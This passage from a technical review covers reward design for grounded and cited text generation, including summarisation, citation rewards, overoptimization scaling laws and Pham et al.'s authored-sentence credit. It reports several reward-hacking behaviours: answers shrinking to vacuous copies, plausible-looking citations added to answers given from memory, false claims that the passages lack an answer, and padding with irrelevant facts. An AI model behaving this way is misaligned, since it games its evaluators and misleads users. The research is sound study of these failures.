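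A: 0.9 × log 0.1 − 0.1 × log 1 = −2.07

B: 0.9 × log 0.9 − 0.1 × log 5 = −0.26

Training therefore favors B, despite its KL penalty. B would lose its lead only if the policy became about 390 million times as likely as the anchor model to write it. For a 20-token summary, that is an average factor of 2.7 per token. Doubling α to 0.2 lowers this limit to about 6,600 times, or 1.6 per token, which keeps the policy much closer to its starting point.

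The logarithm also means that the policy gains most by fixing summaries to which the judge assigns a very low probability. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds almost nothing.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy writes summaries for a batch of 32 articles.
2. The judge scores each summary against its article, and the program computes the KL terms.
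3. A second model, the value network, estimates the total reward from each unfinished summary. Tokens that lead to more reward than it estimated become more probable, and the others become less probable.
4. The value network adjusts its estimates to fit the rewards.

Training took 20,000 steps. For the first 5,000, only the value network learned, because poor value estimates could have damaged a policy that already wrote good summaries.

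### The judge's score and human ratings

Roit and colleagues compared two versions of their method with supervised models, including two that used the same judge offline. One trained only on the 60% of examples that the judge passed, and the other used control codes. Three people also rated each of 100 summaries from most of the models. Q², in the third column, is a held-out judge that compares answers to questions about the summary and the article.

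| Model | Passed by the judge (%) | Q² | Supported, human (%) | Has the main idea, human (%) | Concise, human (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 41.1 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.5 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 20.7 |
| Supervised, control codes | 71.6 | 43.3 | not rated | not rated | not rated | 20.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
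| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |
| Human-written summaries | not given | not given | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | not given |

The two reinforcement learning versions also sampled text differently, so α does not account for the whole difference between them.

Human raters also saw the improvement. With an α of 0.1, the judge's score rose by 31 points and the human rating by 29. Filtering raised the judge's score by 11 points but the human rating by only four, which could be due to chance. Filtering probably helped less because the model trained on filtered data still learned only from summaries that people had written, while the policy received scores for its own mistakes.

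The judge nevertheless greatly overstated how many summaries were supported. After training, it passed 94.7%, while the raters accepted 56.6%. If the 100 rated summaries are typical, the judge passed at least about half of the unsupported summaries before training and at least about 88% afterwards. These are minimums because they assume that it passed every summary the raters accepted. Training had removed many of the errors the judge could detect, so the judge missed most of those that remained, and more training against it could do little to remove them.

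Roit and colleagues examined the 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28, the problem was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The judge had passed most of these additions, possibly because it had learned such facts in training. Five other summaries contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions.

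Raters found the main idea in more of the summaries, although a reward for support alone could easily have made them less useful. The ratings overlap somewhat, since a summary that gets a key fact wrong can also fail to convey the main idea. The policy used more of the article's words but did not copy long passages, and the average copied stretch was still only about one word long.

### Shorter summaries

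To see what the policy had learned, the team tracked the summaries of 200 articles during training with an α of 0.2. They studied 60 whose verdict changed, usually from fail to pass. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, such as shortening "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". Leaving out a doubtful detail is often the right correction, but a policy can also earn reward by leaving out details that the article supports.

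The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, took this much further in the same experiment, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the human ones while the judge's score rose. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept nearly their original length. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger policies can score well with the judge while keeping the KL penalty low, and that a larger anchor model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability. A small model trained with different settings avoided the collapse, and its summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, down from 20.5.

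The method also needed no new ratings for other kinds of text. On Reddit posts, the judge passed 99.4% of its summaries, compared with 94.6% for a model OpenAI trained on human preferences. However, the supervised model already scored 94.1%, and nobody rated these summaries by hand.

### Separate rewards for answers and citations

One reward per output is enough for a one-sentence summary, but a longer answer can contain both good and bad citations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, gave Llama 2 7B three rewards based on the ALCE benchmark:

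| Reward | Amount | Where the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.2 for each key fact in the answer, −0.2 for each one missing | End of the answer |
| Citation recall | +0.2 for each sentence its citations support, −0.2 for each other sentence | End of the sentence |
| Citation precision | +0.2 for each relevant citation, −0.2 for each irrelevant one | End of the citation |

Suppose an answer contains one of two key facts, so its correctness rewards cancel out. It has two sentences with one citation each, and only the first citation supports its sentence. For citations, the first sentence earns 0.4 and the second loses 0.4. If the model receives only the total at the end, it gets zero, which doesn't distinguish the supported sentence from the unsupported one. With separate rewards, it receives the gain for the first sentence and the loss for the second.

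The team started from a model that had learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT. They tried reinforcement learning and also rejection sampling, which uses the rewards to choose the best continuation sentence by sentence and then fine-tunes the model on the results:

| Training | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, recall | ASQA, precision | ELI5, correctness | ELI5, recall | ELI5, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
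| Starting model | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one total reward | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, separate rewards | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 11.7 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Both methods, separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

In reinforcement learning, separating the rewards raised citation precision by about two points and barely changed recall. Rejection sampling helped more, and combining the two methods gave the best citation scores. The same entailment model computed both the citation rewards and these scores, so the true gains may be smaller.

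Removing rewards showed that the model needs all three. With only the correctness reward, rejection sampling produced longer answers on ASQA that included slightly more key facts, but citation recall fell from 77.7% to 49.5%. With only the citation rewards, the model found fewer of the right answers on QAMPARI (12.6% instead of 17.5%), and its citations there did not improve.

Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the best model and reported the types of citation error as percentages, which correspond to 19 errors. The model misread or wrongly combined the cited passages in 12 of these, added a redundant citation in six, and cited the wrong passage number in one.

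### Which words get the credit

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output earned its reward. In the method of Roit and colleagues, the value network does this. If its estimate of the expected reward drops when the policy writes "by a Beatle", the penalty falls mostly on those words. GRPO has no value network. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that GRPO applies an answer's advantage equally to all its tokens. Supported sentences in a low-scoring answer therefore become less probable too, as they do with DPO. Their probability may recover when they appear in better answers, but that takes more samples.

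Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, assign credit sentence by sentence to small models that write out their reasoning before answering. A classifier checks each reasoning sentence against the source. The system cuts the text at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from there. Both versions share the same beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from their endings. If the old version earns 0 and the new one earns 1, the shared part in effect receives the average, 0.5, while the old ending is marked down by 0.5 and the new one up by 0.5. When the final answer is correct, each reasoning sentence also earns +1 if the source supports it and −1 if it doesn't.

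In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a separate language-model judge rated 66.2% of answers faithful before training, 77.3% after ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final answer, and 79.8% after training with the new method. The new method's advantage over GRPO was mostly in accuracy, which fell from 44.9 to 38.7 with GRPO but rose to 62.3 with the new method.

*GRACE* (2026) uses a simpler reward, the share of reasoning steps that a 4-billion-parameter judge labels as faithful. A larger model evaluates the results, but both models come from the Qwen family and may make some of the same mistakes.

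### A reward with five terms

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about tables. The models list their reasoning steps and cite the table cells behind each one. The reward is

reward = answer + 0.3 × citation validity + 0.5 × entailment + 0.2 × parsimony + format

| Term | What it measures | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
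| Answer | Word overlap with the right answer | Well-cited steps that lead to a wrong answer |
| Citation validity | Share of cited cells that exist in the table | Citations of rows or columns that don't exist |
| Entailment | Average probability that the cited cells entail each step | Citations of real but irrelevant cells |
| Parsimony | 1 for steps citing up to three cells, falling to 0 at eight | Citing the whole table to be safe |
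| Format | −1 if a program cannot read the output, otherwise 0 | Loss of the required structure |

Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned the format from 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cited existing cells almost every time, but their average entailment score was 0.22 until GRPO raised it to 0.83.

Removing one term at a time from the reward of the two largest models had these effects:

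| Reward | Entailment, Qwen 7B | Parsimony, Qwen 7B | Entailment, Llama 8B | Parsimony, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Without entailment | 0.117 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.996 |
| Without parsimony | 0.952 | 0.604 | 0.899 | 0.575 |
| Without citation validity | 0.934 | 0.993 | 0.938 | 1.000 |

Without the entailment term, the models still produced tidy answers that cited a few real cells, but the cells rarely supported the steps. Without the parsimony term, they cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two.

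The same entailment model supplied the reward and the evaluation, and there were no human ratings. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge the problem but offer two reasons for confidence, both weak. The first is that the entailment score collapses without the entailment reward, but a score can be expected to fall when training stops rewarding it, whether or not it measures real support. The second is that the answers improved as well, but they also improved without the entailment reward, and for Qwen 7B they were slightly better without it.

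Another reason for doubt is that the judge receives only the values in the cited cells, without the column headings. For the step "Team A had 15 wins", its input might be just "Team A" and "15", which doesn't show what the 15 counts. A model can score 0.97 on such evidence only if the judge is lenient or the steps add very little to the cells. The outputs did become much shorter, and some models ended up with a single reasoning step.

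### Weights and conditions

When a reward adds its terms together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on training models to write research reports, uses this citation reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × citation F1 + 0.4 × format

A report with perfect formatting and no supported claims still gets a reward of 0.4. This is less of a problem in GRPO when every report in a group has perfect formatting, because their rewards then differ only because of citation F1.

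The judge's instructions can matter as much as the weights. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a statement counts as fully supported if the source supports most of its information. A policy can therefore add a small invented detail without losing reward, although the statement would fail AIS. *DR Tulu* (2025), which also trains models for research reports, gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. When a claim has no citation, the judge in *DR Tulu* decides whether it needs one, so a policy cannot avoid low scores for bad citations simply by leaving citations out.

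Other developers make one reward term conditional on another. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to search medical sources and cite them in its answers. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation or one that didn't support them rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and add plausible-looking citations.

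They then gave credit for a correct answer only if an entailment model judged every claim to be supported by its citations, because an average can hide a single unsupported claim. The share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. GPT-5.5, which was not used in the reward, judged the claims, so the 4.7% figure is better evidence than a score from the training judge.

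The reward also includes a penalty for each search. A claim's score is the highest among its cited documents, so without this penalty a policy could raise its reward by searching more and citing more documents per claim until one passed by chance.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) puts the condition the other way round, and gives credit for evidence only if the answer is correct:

reward = (1 − α) × correct + α × correct × evidence score

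"Correct" is 1 or 0. If α is 0.3, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.7 without evidence and 1 with the best evidence in its group, while a wrong answer receives 0. This keeps the policy focused on finding the answer, but it can get most of the reward without any support. The stricter condition of Chen and colleagues is easier to defend for medical advice, because a clinician may act on the reasons as well as the answer.

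The strict condition works poorly if the policy cites badly at first. When every answer in a group fails, none gets credit for accuracy and all receive the same penalty for poor support. Their rewards then differ only in the terms for relevant searches and fewer searches, so training would teach the policy how to search but not how to cite. This is a good reason to begin with supervised training on answers that an entailment model has already passed, as Chen's team did.

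### The cost of each score

Roit's team chose an entailment model partly because it needs only one pass over the article and summary. Judges that generate and answer questions can show which words are wrong, but they take much longer. Even with an entailment model, 20,000 training steps with 32 summaries each require about 640,000 verdicts. Those verdicts would cost about $360 with an entailment model of that size and $5,300 with GPT-4, at the 2024 prices the MiniCheck team measured and assuming texts of similar length. Finding good settings took 24 such runs, the equivalent of 1,088 days of computing on one Google TPU chip.

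Smaller models and shorter training greatly reduce the computation this method needs. For each model, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used 500 questions with eight answers each, so the judge scored about 4,000 outputs. Their experiments took a total of 37 hours on one graphics processor. Most of that time was spent on reinforcement learning, which included generating the answers as well as judging them. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) notes that developers increasingly use small classifiers as reward models because they cost less to run than language-model judges.

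A developer who has reference answers with citations does not need the entailment judge for this part of the reward. *GenProve* (2026) compares each sentence's citations with those in a reference answer, including whether the sentence quotes its source, condenses it or draws an inference from it. The comparison takes little compute, but as with the rewards of Pasunuru and Bansal, a policy can lose reward for a sound statement that the reference does not contain.

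## How models raise the judge's score without better grounding

A judge's score can rise during training even though the answers are no better grounded. One cause is that the judge overrates some outputs, and training makes those outputs more common. Another is that the score doesn't fully measure grounding, so it can rise even if the judge is right about every sentence.

A policy asked for George Harrison's age might add "It was the first solo album by a Beatle" to its answer. This addition raises its reward only if the judge wrongly marks the sentence as supported, so a more accurate judge would solve the problem. But even a perfect judge would give full marks to a reply that states only the album's release date and not Harrison's age, because the source supports the date.

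*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such problems to compression. An evaluator reduces many qualities of an answer to one number, so very different answers can get the same score, and training favors whichever are easiest to produce.

### How far optimization helps

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with scores from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

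They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model by the square root of the KL divergence, d. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The gain in the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

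reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the data. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it peak sooner. After the peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With 16 candidates, the gain is already 0.99. Beyond the peak, generating more candidates takes more compute and makes the chosen answer worse. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

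Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Two mechanisms explain the shape of these curves. The first is noise in the proxy's scores. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, then on average

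gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. Similarly, when Bohnet's team used AutoAIS to choose the sources, the AutoAIS score rose more than the human ratings did. But this kind of noise only slows improvement and cannot make quality fall. Quality falls mainly because some outputs are unlike any in the proxy model's training data, and the proxy's scores for them may have little to do with quality.

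One defense is to collect new labels on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the gain from reinforcement learning. They did not test this prediction.

More labels help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the permitted KL divergence K. It grows roughly as

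√(the smaller of log M and K)

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. A policy that moves much further than log M from its starting point gains nothing more and risks over-optimization. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score.

Neither study used human ratings or tested judges of support. Their results give good reason to expect a peak when a policy trains against an entailment model, but they don't show where it would occur.

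### When a KL penalty fails

Developers usually use a KL penalty to keep a policy from over-optimizing. In experiments by Gao's team, the penalty acted like stopping training early. The policy had the same gold score at a given KL divergence with or without it, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance that an output's reward exceeds t is 1/t³, and that the highest rewards come from errors. A policy could behave normally 99% of the time and produce an output with a reward above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by at least about 10, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.15, less than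 that of picking the better of two answers. If it instead produced an output with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would still rise by at least about 10, but the divergence would fall to about 0.0003. The penalty would then be close to zero, even though the policy's outputs were no better than before.

A reward with an upper limit cannot fail in this way. The share of supported sentences is at most 1, and the log-probability that Roit's team used is at most 0. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models, which have no such limit, also looked light-tailed.

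The penalty works if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, but such independence is unlikely in practice. Suppose a judge is exactly right about very good and very bad texts but makes large random errors about average ones, and these errors cancel out at every level of quality. The texts with the highest scores will still mostly be average ones with large errors in their favor, because such errors are more common than texts that deserve such high scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence between error and quality explains why Gao's team saw the gold score fall.

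All of these results concern errors in the reward. They don't cover a reward that measures support correctly and leaves out everything else.

### Why copying pays

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise.

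Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that have support, and s_a the share of authored sentences that do. The reward is the weighted average of the two:

reward = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, the reward rises as the model copies more and writes less. Suppose the support rate is 0.80 for authored sentences (s_a) and 0.95 for copied ones (s_c). Raising the copied share from 0.3 to 0.9 then lifts the reward from 0.845 to 0.935, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

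Pham's team sampled answers from four models on four sets of questions. Authored sentences lacked support 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, according to the checker that supplied the reward, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. Human annotators also found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, among 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, a dataset of text generated from supplied documents. The checker's higher scores for copied sentences are therefore mostly justified. Copying also explains why extractive summaries scored 99.4% on AIS.

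The incentive to copy also affects systems that only rerank answers. Picking the highest-reward answer out of eight increased copying for every model and question set. The incentive also extends to wording that is similar to the passages but not copied exactly. Among sentences that two of the models wrote rather than copied, the checker passed 75% of the third least like the passages and 91% of the third most like them.

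### Training on the share of supported sentences

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to raise this reward. The prompt told it to write a complete answer in its own words. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with one, GRPO with a penalty for copying, and DPO on pairs ranked by the reward. These are the results on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions:

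| Training | Reward | Exact match (%) | Words per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) | Vacuous sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

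Exact match is the share of reference answers that appear in the text. A sentence is vacuous if the checker would pass it even when given only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

With plain GRPO, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while responses shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained far fewer of the correct answers. By the end of training, 81% of responses had no authored sentence at all. The effect was stronger for Llama-3.1-8B in the same experiment, which mostly wrote sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward was 99.8, but its exact match was only 0.5. The smallest model in the study by Roit's team had collapsed in a similar way.

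The KL penalty stopped copying from increasing, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more than twice as often. A stronger penalty would not have solved this. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is now the weight of the penalty. Pham's team used 0.04. At that setting, an answer with a reward of 1.0 gains a factor of about 12 over an answer with a reward of 0.9. If β were 0.4, the factor would be about 1.3. A larger β weakens the incentive to copy, but it weakens the incentive to write better sentences just as much.

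The copy penalty subtracted a multiple of the copied share from the reward, chosen so that a copied sentence earned no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell sharply, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. When asked what Linux is and why it is popular, it replied that the passages did not contain the answer, although they described Linux and explained its popularity. Across all the models and question sets, the passages answered the question at least partly in 47% of such refusals. The judge must often have accepted false claims about the passages, so this exploit relied on the judge's errors as well as on the gap in the reward.

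DPO also increased copying. When the team used only pairs whose two answers copied about equally, the increase was smaller, but the copied share still rose to 44.9%.

### Credit for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which changes both the reward and the advantage in GRPO. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied from the passages.
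2. The checker does not pass it when given only the question.
3. The checker passes it when given the passages.

With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that passes all three earns

credit = 1 + log₂ p

where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 at the threshold, 0.49 at a probability of 0.7, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. A sentence that fails any test earns 0.

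GRPO computes one advantage for each answer and assigns it to every sentence in that answer. ASC uses the same formula to compute an advantage for each sentence, comparing the sentence's credit with the credits of all sentences in the group of sampled answers.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to the question about Harrison's age. The first copies the release date and adds "'Wonderwall Music' came out." The passages support both sentences, so this answer's reward is 1. The second answer says "Harrison was 25", which the checker gives a probability of 0.9. It also includes the unsupported claim about the Beatles, so its reward is 0.5.

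| Sentence | Advantage in GRPO | Credit in ASC | Advantage in ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, copied | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "'Wonderwall Music' came out." | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Harrison was 25." | −1 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
| "It was the first solo album by a Beatle." | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO makes the only useful sentence less probable, while ASC raises the probability of that sentence alone. Under ASC, a sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative as long as at least one sentence earns credit.

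In real samples, GRPO distinguishes little between kinds of sentences. Among the sentences whose probability it would change, it would raise the probability of 72% of the copied ones, 59% of the vacuous ones and 76% of the authored ones that were informative and supported.

Pham's team trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of questions and tested them on five. They compared ASC with GRPO under both penalties and with a sentence reward, which also scores each sentence but doesn't test for copying or vacuity. The table shows averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family and was not used in training, judged the errors. A smaller version of MiniCheck counted the supported sentences.

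| Training | Authored sentences with errors (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 3.9 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

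The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model writes so little. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. With ASC, the model never copied or refused more than the original model did.

The sentence reward compares better with ASC than this table suggests. Its average error rate was lower than ASC's on the other three models. Pham and colleagues exclude most of those results from their ranking because copying rose by more than 3 percentage points after training, which they count as a shortcut. With a 10-point limit, ASC has the lowest error rate in 8 of the 20 combinations, down from 18 with the 3-point limit. ASC's advantage therefore depends partly on how much copying matters to the developer.

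Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. They labeled one authored sentence from each model for 250 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered. Of these sentences, 33.2% lacked support before training and 24.8% after training with ASC, a drop of about a quarter. On the same set of questions, the error rate measured by Gemma fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The two samples differ, but Gemma's rates are also low because the team counted an error only when Gemma rated one as almost completely certain.

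ASC's answers contained more supported statements, but there is little evidence that readers would find the answers better as a whole. Two language-model judges chose ASC's answers over the original model's about half the time (51.0% and 49.1%). Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied, a difference that could be due to chance.

Removing parts of ASC shows what each one does. Without the copy test, copying on Qwen3.5-9B rose to 33.3%, above its level before training. Without the vacuity test, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. With the whole-answer advantage, the model wrote more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five question sets. Giving every passing sentence the same credit raised the error rate on all five.

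ASC's copy test only compares words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored, although ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations. Its vacuity and support tests depend on the same checker, so any false sentence that the checker reliably passes still earns credit.

The third limit is that ASC rewards supported sentences but never a justified refusal. Gemma judged that the passages did not answer the question in 85% of the original models' refusals, so most of these refusals were right. After training with ASC, the models answered most of those questions anyway. When Gemma compared such an answer with the original refusal, it preferred the answer only 32% of the time. Adding preference pairs with refusals, as Song's team did, might correct this, but nobody has tested the combination.

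### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, treat copying from the source as the goal. They argue that in medicine, a patient or clinician may not know enough to notice that a paraphrase has changed the meaning. A copied sentence is itself the evidence, and a program can confirm that it appears in the source by comparing strings.

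Their method first prompts a model to write answers that copy heavily from the source. One version only reorders sentences from the source, another adds short transitions, and a third revises a draft until it copies enough. They then use DPO to train the model to prefer these answers to ordinary ones. They trained on only 365 questions with their source passages.

FaithEval includes passages that contradict well-known facts, and the model must answer from the passage. With the new method, Llama-3-8B reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. Two other models gained 12.2 and 24.5 points over the best earlier method. Copying an irrelevant sentence from the source raises the share of supported sentences but not accuracy, so these gains are better evidence of improved grounding than a support score.

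But copying may not explain all of the gain. Where reference answers were available, Long and colleagues added the correct answer to the preferred text and wrong answers to other candidates, which directly trains the model to answer from the passage. The model also trained on 241 questions from FaithEval. The team left these out of the test, but the remaining test questions were of the same kind.

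The disagreement with Pham's team is mainly about purpose. A quotation is safer than a paraphrase for a drug dosage or the wording of a contract, and Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary support reward is suitable there. When an answer has to combine several passages or explain something to a beginner, the useful sentences are often in none of the sources. A developer who wants quotations should mark them so that readers can tell the source's words from the model's. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained to copy will reproduce a source's mistakes and biases word for word.

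### Accurate answers to a different question

A model can also raise its score by adding true facts that don't answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that few details about him were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A judge that checks only whether claims are true would give this answer a high score.

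Their reward uses VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. It therefore rewards factuality more than attribution to a given source, but the same problem arises when the reference is a set of retrieved passages. If an answer contains T claims, F of which have support, the reward is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

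The first term measures precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on different combinations of these terms, and then had GPT-4o compare the results with the original model's answers. The figures are averages over six sets of questions:

| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model (%) |
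|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Adding a reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the answers did worse in GPT-4o's evaluation. The trained model had added general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding a relevance term to the reward mostly solved the problem, but increasing the weight on detail brought it back.

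Chen and colleagues expected a reward for precision alone to produce short answers, since one fact is easier to get right than 50. In this experiment, the number of supported claims rose instead. The reward formula may be the reason. The team added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an answer with one claim gets only 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with nine gets 0.9 if all are correct.

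Ordinary fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers to each question did reduce detail, lowering the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. For DPO, the team paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, so that the model could not learn to prefer short ones. This kept the level of detail, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's answers to the original's only 37.8% of the time.

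The final evaluation used the original version of VeriScore and a different relevance judge, so the gains are not specific to the models that supplied the reward. But the evaluation included no human ratings, and both versions of VeriScore check claims the same way.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects quality in a similar way, with a general score from a preference model and a penalty for overly long answers. A length penalty discourages padding but would worsen the collapse into 14-word answers, so developers need to know whether their model's answers are getting longer or shorter before they add one.

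### How to evaluate a trained model

A higher training reward can show that optimization worked, but not that the answers improved. In experiments by Pham's team, every method raised the reward, including those that made the answers worse. A sound evaluation compares the trained model with the original on the same questions, using measures that the training did not reward.

At least one judge should come from a different model family than the judge used in training. Pham's team used two checkers besides Gemma. ASC's authored sentences had more support than the original model's in all 20 combinations under one checker and in 19 under the other. The smaller MiniCheck model's result is weaker confirmation because the checker used in training is a version of the same system.

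Developers should also test whether the judge itself favors copying or padding. Pham and colleagues did this before they compared whole answers. They wrote three sets of instructions for Gemma and tried each on altered answers from the original models:

- When one version copied a fact from the source and the other put it in new words, an unbiased judge would choose each about half the time. With the instructions they chose, Gemma preferred the copied version 47% of the time.
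- When one version had an extra sentence that repeated an earlier point, Gemma preferred it 16% of the time.
- When one version contained an unsupported sentence in place of a supported one, Gemma preferred the intact version 99% of the time.

The second judge, a Mistral model, preferred copied text 63% of the time under the same instructions. It would therefore tend to underrate a model that writes in its own words.

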